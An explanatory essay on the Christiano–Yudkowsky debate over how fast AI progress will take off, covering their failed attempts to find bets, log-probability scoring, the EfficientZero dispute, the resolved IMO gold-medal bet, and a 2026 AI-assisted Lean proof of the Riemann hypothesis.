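Most of the numbers are Christiano's, and some are quick guesses. He gave the Tesla figure within a minute of Yudkowsky's question, along with a 10% chance that Waymo, the self-driving company, would cover about half of big US cities if Tesla failed. He then said he didn't know whether the numbers made sense. The forecasts that matter most for takeoff, about spending, research and the size of jumps, are the hardest to score because most are expectations with no date.

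### Both men claimed the same trends

Each man thought his own view described the ordinary world, so each planned to forecast the next few years by looking at the graphs. On 22 September Yudkowsky used an imaginary exchange to show how a bet would fail. In it, the time AI takes to go from human to superhuman level has been shrinking, and Christiano bets that it will keep shrinking. Yudkowsky protests, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", because he thinks Christiano's theory implies a constant time. The imaginary Christiano replies that he gets to follow trends like any other good forecaster.

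Cotra kept proposing ways around this. She suggested picking a set of performance measures and betting on how many would break, within two or three years, from the trend relating a model's size to its score. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected benchmark trends to hold in the short run even if his own view was right, because researchers work towards a benchmark until a good score stops meaning much. He thought people's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to game, but also much harder to bet on.

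Cotra then proposed looking for places where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions. Christiano said he was happy to take either side of such a forecast in machine learning. Yudkowsky liked the idea because he would respect anyone who beat the superforecasters, even if he had made no forecast himself. Shulman pointed them to a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, but it didn't lead to a bet.

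Yudkowsky thought they should work backwards from the end of the world instead, and ask which events would make each of them feel he was living in the other's world. For him, somebody spending more than $50 billion to train a single model would make the world look slightly more like Christiano's, and $10 trillion would make it look much more so. Ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year would be another sign.

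Christiano named signs pointing the other way:

- AI that could run a factory for building factories, which hardly anybody was using
- AI able to replace programmers, while investment in improving it stayed small
- a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what DeepMind spends on research
- a period in which larger models stopped getting better until one clever idea made something crazy happen

These lists are more useful than most of the forecasts because the two men wrote them before the events and described things outsiders can see. But they are not bets. Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's theory did not predict when anyone would spend $50 billion, so events could confirm it but not contradict it by any particular date.

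### The Riemann hypothesis

A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, looked like the best candidate for a bet. Yudkowsky suggested that such a proof would earn nobody much money, so it had no special place in Christiano's economic story. Yudkowsky thought AI could do such a thing long before it had much effect on the economy, and he wanted Christiano to agree that an early machine proof would favor Yudkowsky's view over his own.

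Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before steady 7% growth, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. That would have been a large disagreement, but Yudkowsky said he was not 90% confident of a proof at all. If he gave a high probability to that order of events, it would be because he doubted the growth would ever come. He also feared that growth in world output might reach 7% for reasons that had little to do with AI. When he tried to estimate the chance of the proof itself, he got 65% if timelines were long and 40% if the end came within about five years, since fewer people would get round to it in the shorter time.

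Two days later Christiano had lost interest in using the question as a test. He could not tell where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things an AI could do, and he thought 7% growth would come so close to the end that there would be plenty of time for the proof first. The two forecasts in the table can't be scored against each other, because Christiano timed the proof relative to economic growth and Yudkowsky timed it relative to the end of the world.

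### How big can one idea be?

On 24 September, they came closest to betting on a measurable disagreement. Christiano had said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation did more good than quadrupling spending on computing power. Yudkowsky thought this sounded like a bet he would win, and asked whether the transformer would have met that standard when it came out.

Christiano looked at the original paper, which compared translation systems by the computing power used to train them. By his reading, the transformer had needed about 100 times less than earlier systems for English to German and about 10 times less for English to French, both far above a factor of four. The size of these gains surprised him, but he stuck to his prediction that later wins would be smaller. He said that if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory, Google Brain, by a factor of ten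 on translation the following year, that would be "a significant strike against Paul".

Yudkowsky made up a case to find out exactly what would count: in 2023, DeepMind releases a translator nearly as good as a human and shows that it matched the previous best system with 12 times less training compute. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translator would be by then, and whether the people who needed DeepMind's better one would pay enough to cover its development cost. He accepted live chat with a contractor in Indonesia as a valuable enough use.

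The harder problem was getting the data. Their question was about the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would pay to train an outdated model at ten times the usual cost. Christiano suggested learning how much a tenfold increase in size normally improves a model, then using that to convert the new system's lead over its rivals into a compute-equivalent gain. This method is sensible and probably the best thing to come out of the search for bets. But they never settled which fields were crowded enough to count or what the deadline would be, and Christiano ended by saying they should follow up later.

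### Claims that pay out at the end

Yudkowsky's most distinctive claims concern the system that ends the world, which would be the first to reach what he called the real core of generality, or the first whose self-improvement ran away. His view allows almost anything before then, so he could win a bet on these claims only when the world was ending, as with the proposed bet on 10% growth. He thought there was still "some tiny utility" in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end, and Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months.

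The two views should still have had milder disagreements along the way. Christiano argued that if a weird prototype can end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year ought to appear out of nowhere too. By the end of the first night, he had concluded that Yudkowsky did not predict this, because Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to stop a sudden technical advance from earning much. Christiano could then no longer use earnings, his best general-purpose measure of whether an advance was a big deal, so they would have to argue over each case, as they had over whether computer Go was ever a competitive field.

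Christiano's view had the same trouble, though he said less about it. His confident claims were about fields far larger than any in AI in 2021. He estimated that language modelling was then 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and he expected anything close to world-changing AI to be a much more crowded field. Yudkowsky complained on 4 November that whenever he proposed a test, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. Discussing a chart of AI records that he had posted as possible evidence for Christiano, Yudkowsky rightly argued that if jumps in small fields are only weak evidence against Christiano, smooth progress in them is only weak evidence for him.

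### Can a view that predicts little claim past surprises?

When Christiano described how he expected Codex's income to grow, Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't justify being very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano bet on his own forecast and he bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano declined because he had no special confidence that Codex would succeed, only that its value would not jump. A fair bet needed a threshold, with one man predicting a result above it and the other a result below. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition might hold down a company's income even if its product became far more useful.

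On 4 November Yudkowsky gave the general reason, which was that he thought "mostly the future is not all that predictable with a few rare exceptions". Christiano accepted that a person can believe this, but he objected to Yudkowsky also saying, in response to Christiano's essay, that the kind of person who accepts such arguments gets "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano told him that if he wanted to say later that events had vindicated him, "you've got to be able to say something in advance", and that if their two views agreed about everything before AGI, neither of them should claim credit for having predicted it.

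Christiano was right about this. A surprise can look like a point for the person who says surprises happen, but it only counts if he gave that sort of surprise a higher probability than his opponent did, and uneventful outcomes a lower one. Yudkowsky partly conceded on 22 September, saying he had been trying to replace the accusation with a milder one, that his own attempts to reason in Christiano's way accounted poorly for the past.

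Yudkowsky reasonably replied that Christiano didn't need an opponent to build up a record, since he could publish forecasts and beat the market. Christiano was willing to try this with Nvidia, whose lead over other chip designers he expected to shrink. He admitted that he had made the same choice the year before and done worse than if he had held Nvidia, which rose 70% while his semiconductor shares rose 50%.

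### Scoring two people who both say "probably not"

For the Olympiad, the two men did produce a pair of numbers for a dated event. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* restated them after OpenAI announced that a model had solved some formal mathematics problems, so that both men had a last chance to adjust. Neither thought a gold medal likely. To score forecasts like these, take the logarithm to base 2 of the probability that each person gave to whatever happened, and subtract one from the other:

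credit to A over B = log₂(*p*_A / *p*_B)

The result is in bits. One bit of credit means that A gave the event twice the probability B did. Taking Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%:

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by the end of 2025 | 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold by then | 92% | 84% | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The bet is fair even though the payoffs are lopsided. By his own 16%, Yudkowsky expects to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and by his own 8%, Christiano expects to gain about 0.04. The main reason to use logarithms is that nobody can improve his expected score by stating a probability he doesn't believe.

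A single bet of this kind provides little evidence, so a fair comparison needs many. Christiano worked through an example in the November exchange, using earlier probabilities of 4% for himself and 12% for Yudkowsky. If they made eight such bets and none of the events happened, Christiano would be ahead by a factor of two, or one bit of evidence. If one of the eight happened, Yudkowsky would be ahead by a factor of about 1.5.

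On many questions, the two men differed in how widely they spread their probability. Christiano put most of his on a few ordinary outcomes, while Yudkowsky left more for strange ones. When asked about machine translation, Christiano said he would put a somewhat higher probability than Yudkowsky on the best product being a boring one from Google. He expected Yudkowsky to spread his probability more widely over who would make it and how good it would be.

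As an invented example, suppose Christiano gives a 10% chance to a big jump in any given field in a year and Yudkowsky gives 25%. Christiano gains log₂(0.90/0.75), or 0.26 bits, on Yudkowsky for each field without a jump and loses log₂(0.25/0.10), or 1.32 bits, for each field with one. If twenty fields produce two jumps, Christiano finishes 2.1 bits ahead. If they produce four, Yudkowsky finishes 1.1 bits ahead. They break even at about one jump per six fields.

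Describing his position on 26 November, Yudkowsky wrote that if progress is jerky, "Paul wins soft steady Bayes points in most weeks" and Yudkowsky wins back more once every year or two. He compared this to financial markets. Just as markets are efficient nearly all the time but sometimes fail, jerky progress has to look slow nearly all the time.

So a few quiet months can't refute Yudkowsky, but a long quiet stretch would count against him. With the invented figures, he would lose 5.3 bits if twenty fields passed without a jump, which is odds of about 38 to 1 against him. He also couldn't win by pointing to the jumps alone. Christiano had told him on 4 November that citing isolated events to which Christiano gave perhaps a 10% chance counts for little, unless Yudkowsky shows how he gave them a higher chance without losing too much on the other 90%.

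### EfficientZero

The two men settled one dispute during the debate. On 3 November Yudkowsky cited a new paper that he thought was, if true, "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. The paper presented EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had needed 20 billion frames, and a more efficient version that replays past frames had needed 200 million, though MuZero seemed to play better. Yudkowsky thought this was a huge jump in the part of AI closest to AGI, in an area where DeepMind had tried hard.

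Rohin Shah noted from the front page that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous record. Yudkowsky replied that such scores don't measure progress, and that the right question was how many frames the older program would need to catch up. By that evening, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

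Christiano answered the next morning that a fourfold gain was ordinary for this benchmark. He guessed that MuZero had improved on the previous year's best result by a factor of two, and that the best result had improved by a factor of four the year before. MuZero had not been built to learn from so little data, and SPR, a program from a small academic group, held the record. EfficientZero combined MuZero's method of searching ahead through possible moves with SPR's idea of learning to predict the program's whole internal summary of the next screen, which gives the program much more to learn from than the game's rewards alone. Christiano thought an academic asked beforehand would have expected the combination to work.

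Christiano said that if DeepMind had made a similar effort at learning from little data in 2020 and got nowhere, he would have given a new project of that size only a 10–20% chance of big progress. Ngo asked why DeepMind would neglect the problem if it cared about Atari and about learning efficiently. Christiano thought it about 50% likely that DeepMind found this particular benchmark uninteresting.

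Later that day he found a paper in which DeepMind had done much the same thing on harder environments than Atari. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, said a friend at DeepMind had told her that its researchers tried the trick before they were concerned with data efficiency, found that it did not help, and then apparently ignored it for a while.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked on 5 November why the argument hadn't stopped at the figure of a fourfold gain. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. He had first assumed a gain of 10 to 100 times, and he said a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement.

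On 26 November Christiano argued that he deserved credit because the gain was smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had a similar result, and DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about the benchmark. He wrote that he would have had to move towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he should gain credit when two or three were. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". He blamed part of his mistake on rushing back with exciting news without considering that the most exciting of many results is usually less impressive than it looks.

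Christiano deserves credit because he committed himself before he saw DeepMind's paper. The strength of this evidence can't be expressed in bits, since neither man had given a probability for the whole episode. The fourfold figure is also shaky. Gwern got it by extending a graph in a straight line, and EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured the comparison. Christiano agreed the next day that the episode was a small update and belonged in a larger portfolio.

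In answer to Karnofsky's question, Yudkowsky also said that a tenfold gain in efficiency could be enough for the sort of jump he worried about. He thought it more likely, though, that some innovation would make it possible, with a lot of computing power, to do a step that nobody could do before. In his latest version of the story, Google Brain publishes what looks like a 20% improvement, and another project adapts it to make an AI that keeps learning as it runs. Judged by benchmark gains, that paper would be an ordinary result and slight evidence for Christiano's view.

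## Who won the bet on an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad?

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the lowest score that earned a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold by 2025 a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so he gains one bit of epistemic credit. Christiano had also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad by 2025, and no AI did.

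### Points and medals

The Olympiad is for school students under 20, who compete in national teams of up to six. According to the IMO's website, contestants face three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (counting and arranging things). Each is worth up to seven points, and full marks require a complete proof. The organisers aim to make problems 1 and 4 the easiest and problems 3 and 6 the hardest.

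The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the exam. According to the IMO's *Results* page, it was 32 points in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes the regulations, which normally limit medals to half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore gets gold.

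A student can reach 29 points with four perfect solutions and one point for a partial answer on a fifth problem. Under Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, an AI got no partial credit, so it needed five complete solutions in each of those three years. Four would have been enough only if the gold threshold had dropped to 28 or below.

### From a comment thread to a bet

The bet began in the comments under the November 2021 chat logs. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Another commenter pointed out that Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky quickly doubled that figure, saying his probability was at least 16% and that he would have to look into it before he could say how much higher.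 Christiano ended up matching the Metaculus forecast, which left the two men one bit, or a factor of two, apart.

Christiano had started lower, at 4%, on a snap judgment that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He had been at the Olympiad in 2008, and he went through the ten papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive automated theorem prover would do on each. He thought gold was unlikely on four papers and tough but possible on another four, and he could imagine it on the other two. He realized that he had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold, and that an AI could try every year and might get an easy paper. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, which he thought was more informative about AI.

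Christiano set the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, after OpenAI's theorem prover had solved two old Olympiad problems and many from easier American contests. He had suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher probability of a gold if he believed it, since Yudkowsky would then gain more if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain more if none did.

Many people thought an AI gold medal was more likely than either man did. One commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would put the probability above 16%. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy, since he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, a new market on the question stood at 58% until a trader pushed it down to 40%. In early 2023, a LessWrong user bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. Michael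 Vassar, a former president of MIRI, took the other side.

### The terms

Christiano spelled out how he would judge the bet shortly before the 2025 contest, in a long comment on the Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. His main conditions were these:

- The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025. Its makers had to have written the software, built the computers and chosen the settings before they saw the problems.
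- It had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary mathematical language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
- It could generate many candidate proofs, but it had to settle on one per problem, and only a fully correct one counted.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- The company could mark its own work, as long as its verdict looked defensible.

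Christiano also had a rule for companies that reported only some of their running times. Suppose an AI solved problem 4 almost instantly and then solved one of that day's two remaining problems in three hours. He would assume that it had split its time evenly between those two, with two and a quarter hours for each, so he would not count the three-hour solution.

Yudkowsky's wording in 2021 was looser. He talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which could cover an AI built after the contest and tested on problems it had not seen. Christiano said he would have given that version a 10% chance. The distinction did not matter in the end, because an AI gold result came within days of the contest.

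### Silver in 2024

The first serious attempt came a year early. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (25 July 2024) reported that two of the company's systems had together solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions.

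One of the systems, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It combined a language model with the learning method behind AlphaZero, training on each proof it found and checked so that it could find harder ones. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem.

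Yudkowsky would not have won the bet even if the systems had scored one more point, because they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano had also said in advance that nobody would get credit for a silver medal. He thought bronze or silver had perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than gold.

Still, the 2024 result was close to the way Christiano had feared losing. He had worried that a theorem prover would solve the geometry, the equations and the easy problems, fail on the hard combinatorics, and win gold anyway because the threshold happened to be low. He estimated that such a performance would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. In 2024 it fell one point short, and traders on the Manifold market soon put the chance of an AI gold by the end of 2025 at 69%.

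### Gold in 2025

Students sat the 2025 papers in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, announced that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved problems 1 to 5. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that the model had the same two sessions as the students, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI finalized the scores only after all three agreed.

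Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems within the time limit. The Olympiad coordinators who mark the students' work graded the solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points.

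Both systems scored 35, the minimum for gold and a common score among gold medallists that year. The three British gold medallists listed in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) all had the same marks as the AIs, with seven on each of the first five problems and zero on the sixth.

The official grading of Google's entry was less formal than normal IMO marking, which uses a confidential scheme and discussion among several people to keep scores consistent. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Dolinar as warning that the IMO could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether any human had helped. It also notes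 that the models often write many solutions and submit the best, which no student can do.

These objections have little bearing on the bet, though they are good reasons not to rank the AIs alongside the students. Christiano had agreed to let companies mark their own work and to let an AI choose among its own attempts. Both companies published their proofs, and mathematically trained readers who went through several of them found them complete. Both announcements came within a week of the contest, and Christiano had promised to give any attempt that quick the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments. The result still depends on the companies' word that they kept to the time limit and that nobody helped the AIs.

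The Manifold market would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved to yes, and according to a comment under Christiano's original post, he confirmed the result.

### The hardest problem

Christiano had committed in advance to a rule for deciding which problem was the hardest. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 counted instead. He thought computers could solve most geometry problems and many equations by brute force, but would find one-off combinatorics puzzles much harder.

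| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Did an AI solve it within the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | number theory | combinatorics | 6 | no |
| 2023 | algebra | geometry | 3 | no |
| 2024 | combinatorics | algebra | 3 | no |
| 2025 | number theory | combinatorics | 6 | no |

The doubtful year is 2024. Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five students solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted instead, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. The rule helped Christiano here. Without it, his claim would have depended on how long AlphaProof spent on problem 6, and DeepMind's announcement gives no separate time for that problem.

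No AI found the right answer to problem 6 at the 2025 Olympiad, according to *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated problem 6 at 50 and the others at 25 or below. Only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 had reached 50.

Christiano's 4% was on the right side, but it can't be scored against Yudkowsky's forecast, because Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem. Christiano had also guessed in 2021 that an AI good enough for gold would have only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. In 2022 a commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest told him that he had put the two probabilities too close together, since an AI could win gold without coming close to solving the hardest combinatorics. That describes what happened in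 2025 fairly well, although the AIs also solved the easier of that year's two combinatorics problems.

AI solved the hardest problems one year after the bet ended. In July 2026, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, got the first perfect score by an AI, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The gold threshold was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

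*Наздогнав людей* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers by a deadline. It adds that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 out of 42 for all four. With all six problems solved, it no longer matters which one Christiano's rule would have chosen.

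### What one bit is worth

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits, so he would need to win between seven and eight bets at the same odds to make up for the one bit Yudkowsky gained.

If the bet were a fair sample of the two men's judgment, somebody who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano's post originally called this the natural update. A commenter objected that it was far too strong, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose view of AI was right.

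The figure also depends on which event Yudkowsky was forecasting. If his 16% was for the looser event, to which Christiano would have given 10%, the figure falls to log₂(1.6), or 0.68 bits. Both men also did worse than the traders on Manifold, whose 40% price in February 2022 beats Yudkowsky's forecast by 1.3 bits and Christiano's by 2.3. The market was new and behaved oddly at first, so the price's accuracy may have been partly luck. But it weakens any claim that Yudkowsky saw something others had missed.

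The best forecasters of this event thought it fairly likely, and not all of them were outsiders. Some AI researchers also badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, made a forecast for July 2025 as a doctoral student in 2021. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes him as saying that he predicted AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

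### The updates Christiano promised

Christiano wrote in February 2022 that a gold would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He would also accept that his error bars had been too narrow, which was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

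He thought a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". If an ability appears as soon as somebody seriously tries to build it, steady growth in computing power gives less warning that it is coming.

Both updates are larger than they look next to a single bit. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3. Combining the second update with his 8% for gold shows what he must have believed about each kind of world:

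- If a hard takeoff was coming, the chance of gold was 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30, or about 13%.
- If it was not, the chance was 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70, or about 6%.

Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky was right about takeoff, an AI gold medal was nearly as likely as Yudkowsky believed. To be consistent, Christiano should also have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff slightly, to about 28%, if no AI won gold.

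However, he had said he would move in the same direction, but somewhat less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. The 2025 result fits that description exactly, so the full updates he had promised do not apply. He gave no figures for the smaller update.

In 2023 he wrote that once AI had won an Olympiad gold, he would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power (or equivalent improvements in methods) and a serious effort to collect the right training data were not enough to produce AI that transforms research. If the gold came that year, he expected transformative AI well before 2030.

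### Did the bet test smooth progress?

Christiano had also listed reasons why the result would be weak evidence about his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. He described the bet as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so he thought the result could not show which of them understood intelligence better. He added that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, that theorem-proving had little economic value, and that few people had invested in it, so his claim about crowded fields did not apply.

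Christiano was right that there was no clear trend to extrapolate and that the bet mostly tested an intuition. When he set the terms of the bet, the main evidence was a prover that had solved two old Olympiad problems, which was too little to support a forecast for 2025. He later blamed his first, very low estimates on a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and on Yudkowsky having picked the question on which they disagreed most. But he didn't think this explained the whole miss. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

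His point about low investment has held up less well. He was imagining a specialised theorem prover, and a system of that kind came close to gold in 2024. The 2025 golds came from language models, in which the largest AI companies were investing heavily. Noam Brown of OpenAI stressed that its model was not built for the Olympiad and used general-purpose techniques. The gold therefore came from a crowded field, and it is debatable whether it was a jump.

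Epoch AI considered the result a small step. In May 2025, Google had announced that an earlier version of the same system could solve an American olympiad problem that Chen rated 30, harder than any of the five the AIs solved in July. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it four tries. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the new models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps. Brown, however, said the result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI and relied on techniques the company had only recently developed. Both accounts can be true, because a new technique can produce a gain of ordinary size.

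The yearly totals also look smooth. The best AI solved four problems in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026. But a six-problem test is a crude measure, and the totals don't show that between 2024 and 2025 the method changed and the time needed fell from as much as three days to a few hours. Overall, this looks more like Christiano's picture of progress than Yudkowsky's, though it was faster than Christiano had thought likely.

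OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Harmonic, all solved the same five problems in 2025. Rivals in a crowded field should finish close together, but this tie is only limited evidence that they were close. The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, one rated 50 and nothing in between, so one system could have been far better than another and still have scored the same 35 points. Scores on the 2026 paper did not separate the leaders either, since several of them solved every problem.

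## What did AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show about the two views?

AI passed through the human range of mathematical ability much faster than Christiano expected. In July 2024 the best system fell one point short of a gold medal in a contest for school students. By November 2026 AI had settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which both men had given probabilities in 2021. The speed fits Yudkowsky's view better. But rival companies reached this level at about the same time and published partial results along the way, as Christiano would expect when many companies compete.

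### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in that estimate to the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + … to complex values of *s*. The size of the errors depends on where this function equals zero. Some of its zeros are easy to find and barely affect the errors. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

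If so, the count of primes stays as close to the estimate as possible. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. Under the hypothesis, the error at a trillion must be below about 1.1 million, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

### What the two men had said

In September 2021, Christiano estimated a one in three chance that a machine proof would come before steady 7% growth in world output. Yudkowsky had estimated a 40% chance that one would come before the end of the world if the end came within about five years, and a 65% chance otherwise.

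The proof came first, since world output is growing far more slowly than 7% a year. But Christiano had said in advance that this order wouldn't surprise him much, so it can't count heavily against him.

### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that are used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge published only the code, written in the formal language Lean, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

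Four things could go wrong with a proof of this kind, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed them eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled them out within a day:

- The formal statement might not say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
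- The code might not compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- It might prove some other statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- Lean itself might have a flaw. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

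Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check a day later.

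The proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it still takes the central inequality from the Lean code without proving it.

### Was the proof automated?

Alpöge says he had been working with Claude for months and had privately planned since his student days to attack this problem. He noticed that two different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the full problem most like it. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the argument starts on 6 October, and he had the proof about forty days later, by the Sunday before the announcement.

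One step shows how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogue of the hypothesis, which relies on building a function that vanishes many times over at the same point. Repeated vanishing is a notion from calculus with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Using ideas from the simplified setting, they chained together constructions called theta lifts, each standing in for one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected the answer to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge writes that he has little mastery of the area of mathematics this step draws on.

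The word "automated" therefore fits badly if it means that nobody guided the machine, but much better if it means that the machine did most of the mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting", and a less expert user might have got nowhere. If the machine must work without guidance, neither forecast has come true yet. Testing whether a model can find the proof that way will be hard, because any later model can look up the published version.

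### Scoring the forecasts

On the looser reading, the event happened, and both men had given it a probability. Yudkowsky outscores Christiano by log₂(0.40/0.33), or 0.26 bits, on his lower figure and by log₂(0.65/0.33), or 0.96 bits, on his higher one. The higher figure is the natural one because the world had not ended when his five years ran out in September 2026.

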